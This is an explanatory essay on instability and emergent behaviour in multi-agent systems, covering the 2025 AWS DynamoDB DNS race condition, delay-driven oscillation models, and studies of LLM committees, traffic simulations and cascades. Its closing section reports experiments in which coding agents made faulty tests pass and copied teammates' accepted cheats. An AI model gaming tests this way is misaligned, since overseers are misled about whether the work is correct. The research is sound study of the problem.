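At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers lost access to DynamoDB, a database service, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The fault lay in the programs that maintain the service's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program. A Planner regularly produces plans that assign addresses to the service's names. Three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, independently apply the latest plan, so that updates continue if one of them fails. These Enactors are agents that follow simple rules, and the failure took five steps:

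1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the active one, and then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor applied its old plan to the main address record. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it from replacing the newer plan.
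5. The second Enactor deleted this old plan, which left the record empty.

The Amazon engineer Craig Howard gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used locks to take turns, and one had failed to get a lock several times in a row. It waited after each failure before trying again, so it fell further behind. Every update also had to save the previous plan, in case an operator wanted to return to it. That plan no longer existed, so every later update failed and the system could not repair itself.

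Engineers had to fix the record by hand. They had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 am and restored the addresses by 2:25, though some customers had to wait until 2:40 for stored copies of the empty answer to expire. Howard said the responsible team had received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactors, which had failed. Knock-on faults in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

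Amazon also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, because the same race could have occurred in any region. Stopping them was safe because the existing addresses continued to work, but Amazon could not easily add capacity while they were off. By 28 October, engineers had fixed the fault in every region and turned the automation back on.

### Predicting and finding such faults

Nobody could have predicted the date of the outage, because it depended on one Enactor repeatedly losing its turn. Past performance would also have been misleading, because the delays that led to the outage were unusual. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the outage.

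Property prediction was more promising. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used Amazon's public account of the outage to build a simplified model with two Enactors. The model checker stored 23,201 states and found a run that violates the rule "the active plan must never be deleted". The race has the same pattern as C's mistake if Enactors refuse to apply deleted plans, as they do in this model. The slow Enactor checks and then applies its plan, while the fast one applies a newer plan and then deletes old ones. Only one of the six possible orders of these steps deletes the active plan. Younas removed the fault by making the relevant steps indivisible, but acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight.

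Whether a model shows a race condition also depends on how finely it divides the work. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a version in which the race cannot occur because each Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in one indivisible step. The race appeared only when the modeller split this work into three steps.

Amazon's engineers modelled this system only after the outage. They found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a model made at design time would therefore have missed it. The engineers used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model with the code. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications, and others had led to the race. Repeating this comparison after each code change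 might have revealed the problem before the outage. The post also lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan. Engineers had added each of them to make the system more reliable, so checking each one separately would not have been enough.

Fault injection tests the running code instead of a model. Engineers deliberately delay messages, stop processes or cut connections and watch what happens. Pausing one Enactor after its check would have made its plan dangerously old, but the test would probably still have passed unless that Enactor resumed in the short interval between the other Enactor's update and clean-up. To trigger the fault reliably, engineers would have had to pause both Enactors at the right points, so they would have needed some idea of where the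 fault was. Injecting random delays requires less of this knowledge but many more test runs.

Tracing helps engineers explain a failure afterwards. Each message carries an identifier that links it to the event that caused it, so engineers can reconstruct which events happened before which. Amazon's engineers instead had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems by timestamp. Amazon Q helped them narrow the search, but the first failure it identified was at 6:49:33 Universal Time, more than half a minute after the outage began at 6:48. That failure was an effect of the fault, and the engineers worked back from it to the cause.

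## Feedback, delay and sensitivity to small differences

A system has feedback when its own behaviour changes the conditions it responds to next. For example, a heater changes the temperature that its thermostat measures. In a group of agents, each agent's choice changes the conditions for the others, whose responses then change the conditions for the first. The Amazon outage needed one rare order of events, but in a group with feedback, strong responses to old information can be enough to destabilise the group, even when every agent works correctly and the exact order of events hardly matters.

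### Two resources and old information

In 1988 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg modelled what they called computational ecologies, large groups of agents that compete for resources without central control. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, by Youssefmir and Huberman, describes the version with two resources. Suppose agents send their jobs to one of two pools of machines, and *f*(*t*) is the share of agents using pool 1 at time *t*. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, an average of *a* times per unit of time, and picks the pool that seems to offer the better payoff. Its information is out of date by a time *T*, and its estimate of each payoff has a random error with standard deviation *σ*.

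Let ρ(f) be the probability that an agent picks pool 1 when its information shows a share f there. In a short time dt, a fraction a dt of the agents reconsider. Pool 1 loses those of them who were using it, which is a f dt of all agents, and gains a ρ dt, so

df/dt = a [ρ(f(t − T)) − f(t)]

The group is in equilibrium when f = ρ(f). Let x be a small deviation from that share. Close to equilibrium, the graph of ρ is almost a straight line, and if its slope is −b, the equation becomes

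dx/dt = −a x(t) − a b x(t − T)

The number b measures how strongly agents react. If b is 2 and pool 1 has one percentage point too many agents, the probability of picking it falls by two points. Both terms push the share back towards equilibrium, but the second depends on the deviation a time T ago. If the excess has since disappeared, agents still keep leaving pool 1 and the share overshoots.

To find out whether the overshoots shrink or grow, we can try a solution of the form x = e<sup>λt</sup>, which gives λ + a + a b e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0. At the boundary between shrinking and growing, the oscillation keeps a constant size, so λ = iω for some frequency ω. The real part of the equation then gives cos ωT = −1/b and the imaginary part gives ω = a b sin ωT, which equals a√(b² − 1). These have a solution with ω above zero only if b is greater than 1, and the shortest delay that satisfies them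 is

T = arccos(−1/b) / (a√(b² − 1))

For a = 1 and b = 2, this is 2.09/1.73, or about 1.21. Disturbances die out if the delay is shorter than this and grow into an oscillation if it is longer. Each cycle at first lasts about three times the delay. If b is less than 1, disturbances die out whatever the delay.

Only the product of a and T matters. Agents that reconsider once a second on average can tolerate information 1.21 seconds old, and agents that reconsider once a minute can tolerate 73 seconds. Slowing the agents down can therefore stabilise the group even if their information doesn't improve.

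Making the agents' estimates more accurate shortens the longest delay at which the system stays stable. If the payoff of each pool is the share of agents not using it, then b = 1/(σ√π), where σ is the size of the errors in the estimates, so b grows as the errors get smaller.

| Error in estimates (σ) | Strength of reaction (b) | Longest stable delay when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | Any delay is stable |
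| 0.5 | 1.13 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.64 | 0.31 |

Agents with large errors disagree about which pool is better, so fewer move at the same time. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports the same effect in a model of agents that choose whether to cooperate, where enough uncertainty stabilised the group at any delay. But uncertainty also makes agents' choices worse. With the payoffs that Youssefmir and Huberman used, the two pools are equally good when 75% of agents use pool 1, and errors with σ = 0.25 move the equilibrium to 70%.

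### From oscillation to chaos

In the straight-line approximation, an unstable oscillation grows forever. In the full model, the share must stay between 0 and 1, so the oscillation eventually stops growing. *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* (Billard, 2013) lists stability, damped oscillation, persistent oscillation and chaos as the kinds of behaviour found in Huberman and Hogg's model.

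Chaos depends on the shape of ρ. If both pools only get worse as they fill up, a 1996 theorem by John Mallet-Paret and George Sell rules out chaos, and the agents end up at equilibrium or in a regular cycle. In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, pool 1 improves as the first agents join, then gets worse as it becomes crowded. Its advantage over pool 2 is 4f − 5.33f², which is largest when 37.5% of agents use it and negative above 75%.

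The route to chaos is easiest to follow when the delay is very long. Almost every agent then acts on the old information before newer information arrives, so the share is roughly ρ evaluated at the share one delay earlier, and we can calculate it step by step. With σ = 1, it settles at 62%. With σ = 0.5, it alternates between 28% and 84%. As σ falls further, the cycle doubles to four steps, then eight, then sixteen, and each doubling takes a smaller decrease in σ than the one before. Below the value of σ where this sequence ends, the share never repeats for some values of σ, and two runs that start almost identically soon become very different.

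The delay in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations was far longer than the delay at which oscillation begins. For their payoffs, with a = 1 and σ = 0.25, b is about 3.4 at equilibrium, so the longest stable delay is about 0.57 time units. Their agents' newest information was 5 time units old.

### Rewarding diverse agents

The oscillation grows because all the agents act on information of the same age and therefore make the same mistake together. Suppose a proportion p of the agents have current information and the rest still have a delay of T. The equation becomes

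dx/dt = −a (1 + pb) x(t) − a (1 − p) b x(t − T)

Disturbances now die out however long the delay if 1 + pb is greater than (1 − p)b. For b = 2, p must be more than a quarter, so almost three quarters of the agents could have information of any age.

A designer may not know which mixture of strategies will work. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman let the agents find one. Each agent occasionally switches strategy, choosing each option with a probability equal to the share of the group's total payoff that its users are earning. Successful strategies therefore spread. Youssefmir and Huberman show this with 100 strategies that use information between 5 and 45 time units old, with 99% of agents starting on the strategy that uses the newest information. The share of agents using pool 1 swings chaotically at first and then settles. Although no agent has current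 information, their errors partly cancel because agents with information of different ages change direction at different times.

That calculation assumes an unlimited number of agents. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents, bursts of oscillation interrupted the calm. Once the group is stable, all the strategies earn the same, so rewards no longer favour a stable mixture over an unstable one. The mixture drifts at random until it becomes unstable. Oscillation then returns, and the rewards restore a stable mixture. In simulations with 2,000 agents, faster switching between strategies made bursts more frequent but shorter. Adding agents helps less than one might expect, because even small random changes can accumulate over a long calm period. The remedy therefore prevents permanent chaos, but an operator cannot conclude from a month of calm that the next month will be calm too.

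Designers can also vary agents' preferences. Wong, Lim and Gao (2018), in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, gave competing agents random initial biases towards different strategies and found that this reduced their maladaptive behaviour. But *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* proves that, with an unlimited number of agents, varied preferences for resources shift the equilibrium and always worsen the overall result. Varied costs of switching between resources leave the equilibrium unchanged, and in experiments they gave stability with nearly the best payoffs under certain conditions.

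The model is narrow. It has two resources with fixed payoffs, and it describes the average of a very large group, an approach the next section examines. In a simulated group of ten agents in *Beliefs and Cooperation*, random fluctuations blurred the predicted oscillation, so it is unclear how an observer could tell noise from chaos. The agents also follow one fixed rule, whereas a language model might detect the oscillation and wait.

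Learning does not necessarily remove the problem. Billard simulated two agents that adjusted their choices slightly after each gain or loss while using old information about each other. In one game, persistent oscillation began at a delay of between 100 and 150 steps, and its onset again depended on the delay multiplied by the speed of adjustment. Separate runs gradually fell out of step, so the average over many runs eventually showed no oscillation, although every run was still oscillating. An engineer who looks only at average load across many tests could miss the instability.

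### Lyapunov exponents

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small differences grow. If two runs start a tiny distance d<sub>0</sub> apart and their distance d(t) after time t is roughly d<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>, then λ is the exponent. More precisely, λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d<sub>0</sub>) as first d<sub>0</sub> goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. The order of the limits matters because the distance between two runs cannot exceed the size of the system, so it must stay tiny for as long as we measure its growth.

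A positive Lyapunov exponent (λ) limits how far ahead a system's path can be predicted. If λ = 0.5 per step, an error of one part in a million in the starting state grows to 10% after about 23 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about 14 steps. If the exponent is negative, differences shrink and the forecast improves with time.

In a chaotic system, the exponent is positive, and the runs also stay within limits and never settle into a repeating cycle. A positive exponent alone is not enough. For example, two savings accounts that start with different amounts and earn 5% interest move apart exponentially, but both balances are easy to predict.

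### Repeatability and robustness

A system is repeatable if identical starts and inputs always produce the same outcome. It is robust to some kind of change if that change makes little difference to the outcome. A system can have either property without the other. A chaotic equation without random terms is repeatable but not robust to a change in its starting value. A thermostat is robust to people opening windows, though the temperature never follows exactly the same path twice.

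Jones (2026) showed in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that a lack of robustness can also destroy repeatability in practice. A language model normally chooses one token at each step and reads it back as input. Jones instead fed back a weighted average of all possible tokens, so that the state could vary by arbitrarily small amounts and a Lyapunov exponent could be defined. Depending on the settings, the model either repeated a fixed piece of text or wandered chaotically. In some cases the loop reached chaos by repeated period doubling, as in the two-pool example, and the ratios of the gaps between successive doublings approached Feigenbaum's constant, which also appears in many much simpler equations.

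Jones then ran loops twice from the same start, changing only how the processor grouped its calculations. Grouping affects the order of additions and therefore the rounding of the last digits. The text diverged in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. When the grouping stayed the same, all repeated runs were identical. Customers of a shared AI service usually cannot control this grouping, because it depends on which other requests arrive at the same moment.

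These figures do not apply to ordinary text generation, where the model generates one token at a time and small rounding differences usually disappear. When Jones changed the grouping for a 7-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems with ordinary generation, 2.3% of its answers changed.

### Committees that change their decisions

Agents that read each other's messages also form a feedback loop. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested committees of five language-model agents on 12 policy scenarios, on topics such as health care, climate and immigration. Each committee chose one of three options after 20 rounds. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the members' positions and up to 15 earlier arguments, then wrote a new argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option.

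In their cleanest test, Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one processor with fixed settings and no random choices. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting. They checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. Although exact reruns were identical, committees given different versions moved apart over the rounds and often reached different decisions, most of all in four scenarios on health, income, speech and climate.

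To measure the divergence, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round, which gives three numbers per committee. They then averaged the distances between all pairs of committees to get D(t). For example, committees at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 1.41. The slope of the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20 is a rough counterpart to the Lyapunov exponent. In the tests with reworded scenarios, this slope was positive in almost every case.

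Rewording changed some decisions even when each agent gave a single independent judgment, without discussion. It often changed more decisions after a full discussion, especially in three of the four most fragile scenarios. On average, discussion amplified the differences, but in some settings it did not increase them.

Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models by repeating identical prompts at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token, but the runs still differed. In one health scenario, they compared single-model committees with mixed-model committees, and agents with assigned roles, such as defending rights or security, with agents without roles.

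| Committee | Slope | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving the committee members roles increased divergence when they all used the same model and reduced it when they used different ones, so more diversity did not always lead to more divergence. In Hogg and Huberman's model, diversity stabilised the group because agents reacted at different times. Committee members, by contrast, all speak in every round, and their differences give them more to argue about.

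The chair, whose job was to combine the others' views, had the clearest influence of any role. Removing its instructions reduced the estimated divergence in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two. Divergence also fell in all four scenarios tested when agents saw 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, and in both scenarios where Shimao and colleagues limited them to one. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing old arguments, which designers can change. Lower divergence does not show that the decisions improved, since a committee that ignored every argument would also be very stable.

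### Words that were nearly tied

In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), team members Shimao and Khern-am-nuai looked for the places where one run splits from another. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token and, in these tests, picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the top two scores. The researchers made a single small change to the model's internal state at a chosen token and checked whether the text differed within the next ten tokens.

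The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin tokens. The largest change was as big as the internal state itself. Without the two largest sizes, the text branched in 142 of 3,840 trials (3.7%) at low-margin tokens and still in none at high-margin tokens. Changes designed to reduce the margin made the text branch in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for changes of the same size designed to increase it.

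A different word does not always change the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15. Preferences or the decision changed in four, including three that ended with a different decision. They selected these branches because the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often committees' decisions change.

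The experiment also cannot show that committees are more fragile than single agents, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they made no matched comparison with an agent working alone. A single agent would write different text after a changed word too. They did not estimate how often such branches occur in use, because their changes were artificial and did not reproduce the rounding errors of real hardware. Most of the tests used the same small model as the earlier study.

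### Why this is not proof of chaos

Neither committee study proves chaos in the strict sense, and both papers say so. A Lyapunov exponent describes how a difference grows in the limit where its starting size shrinks towards zero, but two different texts must differ by at least one character. A small enough change inside the model usually leaves every chosen word the same, so the text does not change at all. The exponent also describes growth over unlimited time, while the committees met for 20 rounds and the follow-up looked for branches within ten tokens.

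The slope of D(t) can also be positive when committees don't amplify differences. If they moved at random, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a slope to that curve from round 3 to round 20 gives about 0.051, almost the same as for the two commercial committees with roles. Only the committee with several models and no roles had a clearly higher slope. The tests with reworded scenarios had no random choices, but the agents reread the altered scenario in every round, so the difference affected the whole discussion, not just the start.

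Even so, the decisions did change. Someone who relies on a committee's recommendation needs to know whether an irrelevant change of wording would reverse it. Running the committee on 20 rewordings tests this directly, whereas repeating the same wording only shows whether the committee gives the same answer each time.

### A traffic jam of language models

In a 2008 experiment, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a circular track 230 metres long at about 30 km/h. Although nothing blocked the road, waves of stopping and starting soon formed. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the same track with a language model, GLM-4-Flash, controlling each car. Every half second, the model received the car's speed, its distance from the car in front, their relative speed and five seconds of history, and chose how much to speed up or slow down. A separate program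 intervened to prevent collisions.

Waves formed again. The cars' speeds averaged 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.1. When a standard car-following formula controlled all the cars, they moved steadily at 7.8 metres per second. The cars did not exchange messages, so the feedback came only from their movements on the road, as one car's braking changed the gap that the next car had to respond to.

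Qi and Guan tried to reproduce the waves without language models. The formula-driven cars still moved steadily when given different settings or a half-second delay. Random disturbances produced a standard deviation of at most 0.37 in the main tests. Changing the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. Delay of this length therefore does not explain the waves, although delay does explain the oscillations in Huberman and Hogg's model.

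Qi and Guan argue that the models caused hard braking by repeatedly making different choices in similar situations. At one moment, three cars had gaps of 5.5, 5.2 and 5.0 metres. The models slowed the first two slightly and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap. In one run, pairs of cars in similar situations received opposite instructions in 107 of the 600 decision rounds. In their account, these differences gradually narrowed the gaps between cars until one had to brake hard, and the braking then passed backwards from car to car.

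The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The random disturbances Qi and Guan tested were weaker than many of the accelerations the model output, although some of those accelerations were responses to waves that had already formed. Qi and Guan also think the collision-prevention program amplified the differences, but speeds varied even more when they reduced that program to a minimum. They did not run the most direct test, giving all the cars the same target speed. All the results come from one model with instructions in Chinese.

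To test mixed traffic, Qi and Guan replaced some of the 22 formula-driven cars with cars driven by the language model. With two such cars, traffic flowed freely in all three runs. With four, it jammed in three of ten runs, with five in six of eleven, and with six in all ten. The runs with five differed only by random variation, and none ended with an average speed between free flow and a jam. Nobody could have predicted which of these runs would jam, but a forecast of roughly even odds would have been about right.

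The threshold also depended on the space between cars. With 18 cars on the track, jams appeared once between a third and a half of them used the language model. With 14 cars, the threshold rose to between 64% and 79%. With 10 cars, traffic flowed freely even when the language model drove them all. Doubling both the track length and the number of cars made jams less likely.

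## Emergent behaviour and forecasts of a group from its members

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from the agents' interaction and that nobody designed any single agent to produce. Examples are the jam formed by the simulated cars and the way agents in Huberman and Hogg's model swing back and forth between two pools of machines. If an operator instructs every agent to pause at midnight, the pause is not emergent because the operator designed it. If a shared bug crashes every agent on 29 February, the crash is not emergent either, because each agent would also have crashed alone.

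### Emergence, surprise and simulation

People often call a group's behaviour emergent when it surprises them, which makes the label depend on the observer. An engineer who has seen two pools oscillate will expect the same pattern the next time. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, concluded that a definition probably needs neither surprise nor an observer. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, gives a formal definition that uses neither. A group has a negative emergent norm if, from some moment on, the chance that it is breaking a stated rule stays above a chosen level, even though no agent's policy contains the violation. Such a pattern would meet this definition even if we had predicted it years in advance.

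In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a narrower idea, weak emergence. A feature of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules of the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. This resembles Wolfram's computational irreducibility but applies to one feature at a time. In rule 146, the pattern of single cells may be weakly emergent, but the fate of a stretch of full blocks is not, because we can find it with a short calculation.

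The outcomes of agents' interactions can sometimes be predicted, although the computer scientist Nick Jennings, whom Fromm quotes, called them "inherently unpredictable". For example, the oscillation between two pools comes from interaction, and a formula gives the delay at which it starts. That formula would exclude the oscillation if Jennings's claim covered only weakly emergent behaviour, but a faster simulation with the same start and inputs can show weakly emergent behaviour in advance too. Bedau's definition of weak emergence rules out only shortcuts to simulation and, as with irreducibility, there may be a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

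The definition of emergent behaviour therefore does not rule out predicting it, though this is often hard in practice. A simulation of language-model agents can take as much computation as the real run, and it cannot include messages that customers have not yet sent. Fromm expected that people could predict roughly which patterns a system would show, but not exactly when. The traffic jams fit this description, because only their probability was predictable.

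### From one agent's answers to a cascade

Mean-field theory forecasts a group's behaviour by replacing each agent's particular neighbours with their average effect. The equation for the two pools did this by having every agent respond to the share of the whole group that uses pool 1. The method requires knowing how a single agent responds to the others. This is hard to measure in people, but a researcher can describe a situation to a language model and ask for its decision as many times as needed.

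In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested such forecasts on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all using mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. At the start, a random fraction of the agents shared a political post. Every agent with at least one contact that had shared the post then learned how many had, and decided whether to share it too. Sharing was final, but an agent that declined could decide again whenever more of its contacts shared. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers. The experiment used four posts, which called for stopping migration, limiting migration, defunding the police and a right to own guns.

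The forecast starts from f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares a post on a single request when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini measured this by asking the model 200 times for each combination of post, m and k. When one of three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, so f(1,3) = 0.82. For each of the other posts, f(1,3) was at most 0.23. The measurements covered agents with up to 155 contacts and took about two million queries per post.

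Because an agent can get several chances, the forecast also needs F(m,k), the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have. This is one minus the probability that it answered no every time:

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

Suppose every agent has three contacts, and f is 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for three. Then F is 0.2 for one sharing contact, 0.6 for two and 0.96 for three. Let 5% of the agents be seeds. If we follow a random link to an agent, what is the probability q that this agent shares without any influence from the agent we came from? It has two other contacts, and mean-field theory assumes that each of them also shares with probability q, independently of the other. This gives

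q = 0.05 + 0.95 × [2q(1 − q) × 0.2 + q² × 0.6]

The 0.05 is the chance that the agent is a seed, and the two terms in brackets cover the cases where one or two of its contacts share the post. The smallest solution is q = 0.083. Repeating the calculation with all three contacts shows that about 10% of agents end up sharing the post, only about twice the 5% that were seeds.

If we raise f for one sharing contact to 0.82 and leave the rest unchanged, the same calculation gives 96%. Each new sharer can influence two further contacts and now persuades 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 of them on average, so the cascade grows. When f is 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the cascade dies out. In real networks the number of contacts varies, so the full calculation averages over k, giving more weight to agents with many contacts because more links lead to them.

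### Two of ten contacts and twenty of a hundred

Baumann and Starnini found that an agent was much more likely to share a post when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it than when 2 of 10 had. The probability was between 0.20 and 0.94 in the first case, depending on the post, and at most 0.01 in the second. Many older models of contagion assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have done something, which would make the two cases equivalent.

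| Contacts | Fraction at which sharing becomes more likely than not | The same as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12 to 18 |

As agents gain contacts, the fraction of contacts needed falls but the number needed rises, so the model follows neither a fixed-fraction nor a fixed-number rule. These measurements describe one model's behaviour but don't explain it.

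Repeated chances to share widen the gap between agents with many sharing contacts and agents with few. An agent gets up to one chance for each contact that shares. Even if the probability of sharing were 10% each time, an agent with 20 chances would share in 88% of cases, compared with 19% for an agent with two.

### What the forecast got right

Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations, querying the model for every decision, on three kinds of network. Two had random links, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had very many. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 seed fractions.

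The forecasts were close to the simulations for every post and network, including the fraction of agents needed as seeds to turn a small cascade into a large one. On the sparsest network, for example, the forecasts were that the gun-rights post would start a large cascade with about 1.6% of agents as seeds and reach about 73% of agents, while the other posts would spread gradually as the number of seeds rose. The simulations followed this pattern. The largest discrepancy was that the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

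The forecasts failed when Baumann and Starnini replaced f(m,k) with an average that depended only on the fraction of sharing contacts. On the network with hubs, this version predicted that almost any number of seeds would start a large cascade, but the simulated agents needed between 6% and 15%. Agents with ten or more contacts share more readily at a given fraction. They were only 11% of agents but made up 94% of the average, because it gave equal weight to every number of contacts that occurred. On the sparsest network, the average underestimated sharing. It put the chance of sharing the gun-rights post with one sharing contact out of three at 0.45 instead of 0.82, so it missed the large cascade.

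The agents saw only the post, m and k, so f(m,k) describes them completely, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. This makes the close match less surprising. The failure of the averaged version is more informative, because it shows that leaving out one feature of an agent's surroundings can ruin the forecast. Even the successful forecast predicts only the average outcome, and near the tipping point some runs take off while others don't.

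Earlier forecasts did not need to account for how many contacts each agent had. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia predicted how language-model agents coordinate in fully mixed groups, where every agent sees all the others. All agents in such a group have the same number of contacts, so one response curve is enough. They found that agents follow a majority of a given size less strongly in larger groups, so a curve from one group size does not apply to another. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, the largest group they had measured. When they treated it as a response to the fraction of contacts sharing a post, every post spread widely from the smallest seed, but when they treated it as a response to the number, the posts hardly spread.

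The cascade study used one small model, one prompt and four posts. Its agents had no memory, chose only between yes and no, and did not see who had shared the post or why. Nobody tested whether rewording a post would change the responses, although rewording changed the decisions of some committees in Shimao and colleagues' experiments. Agents with memory would need a different formula for F, because their later answers could depend on their earlier ones. The method is also hard to apply to real networks, because the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, and the links are seldom fully known and keep changing.

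### Forecasting whether a team will help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a team of agents would solve more tasks than a single agent. Their predictors were the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of how the teams coordinated. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Agents in the first kind worked separately and pooled their answers, those in the second reported to a coordinator, those in the third debated with each other, and those in the fourth had a coordinator but also messaged each other directly. The newest version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

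Teams made almost no difference on average, but they did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. Financial analysis has parts that agents can research separately, such as news and company filings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The team divided these steps among three agents, and used its limited budget on messages about steps that took one agent a moment.

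The fitted equation accounts for 37% of the variation in performance among combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back. An earlier version, with 180 combinations from four benchmarks, accounted for 51%, so adding two benchmarks made the fit worse. A much simpler equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little to the forecast.

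Choosing a design is easier than predicting its score. The method picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method that used only the model's ability. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the work, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on two benchmarks of software and command-line tasks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and does not claim that it is universal.

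These forecasts cover new combinations within familiar kinds of task, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The scores also measure only how many tasks a team solves, so a team can raise its score by breaking rules that its members would follow when working alone.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete as specified and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code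 that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. The increase therefore did not come from interaction, although Vaid calls it spontaneous emergence. The team's instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without it. A tester could have found this with a single agent, but only by giving it the team's exact instructions.

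Teammates had a larger effect. After each round, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
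|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents could copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, though the code was the same. But 68% is still high, and lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing anonymous cheating code, compared with 4 without it.

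In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. It is unclear how much of this came from seeing the cheat, because Vaid included no comparison group with an empty record in that experiment, and the cheating rate without a cheat in view ranged from zero to 44% in the other experiments, depending on the set-up.

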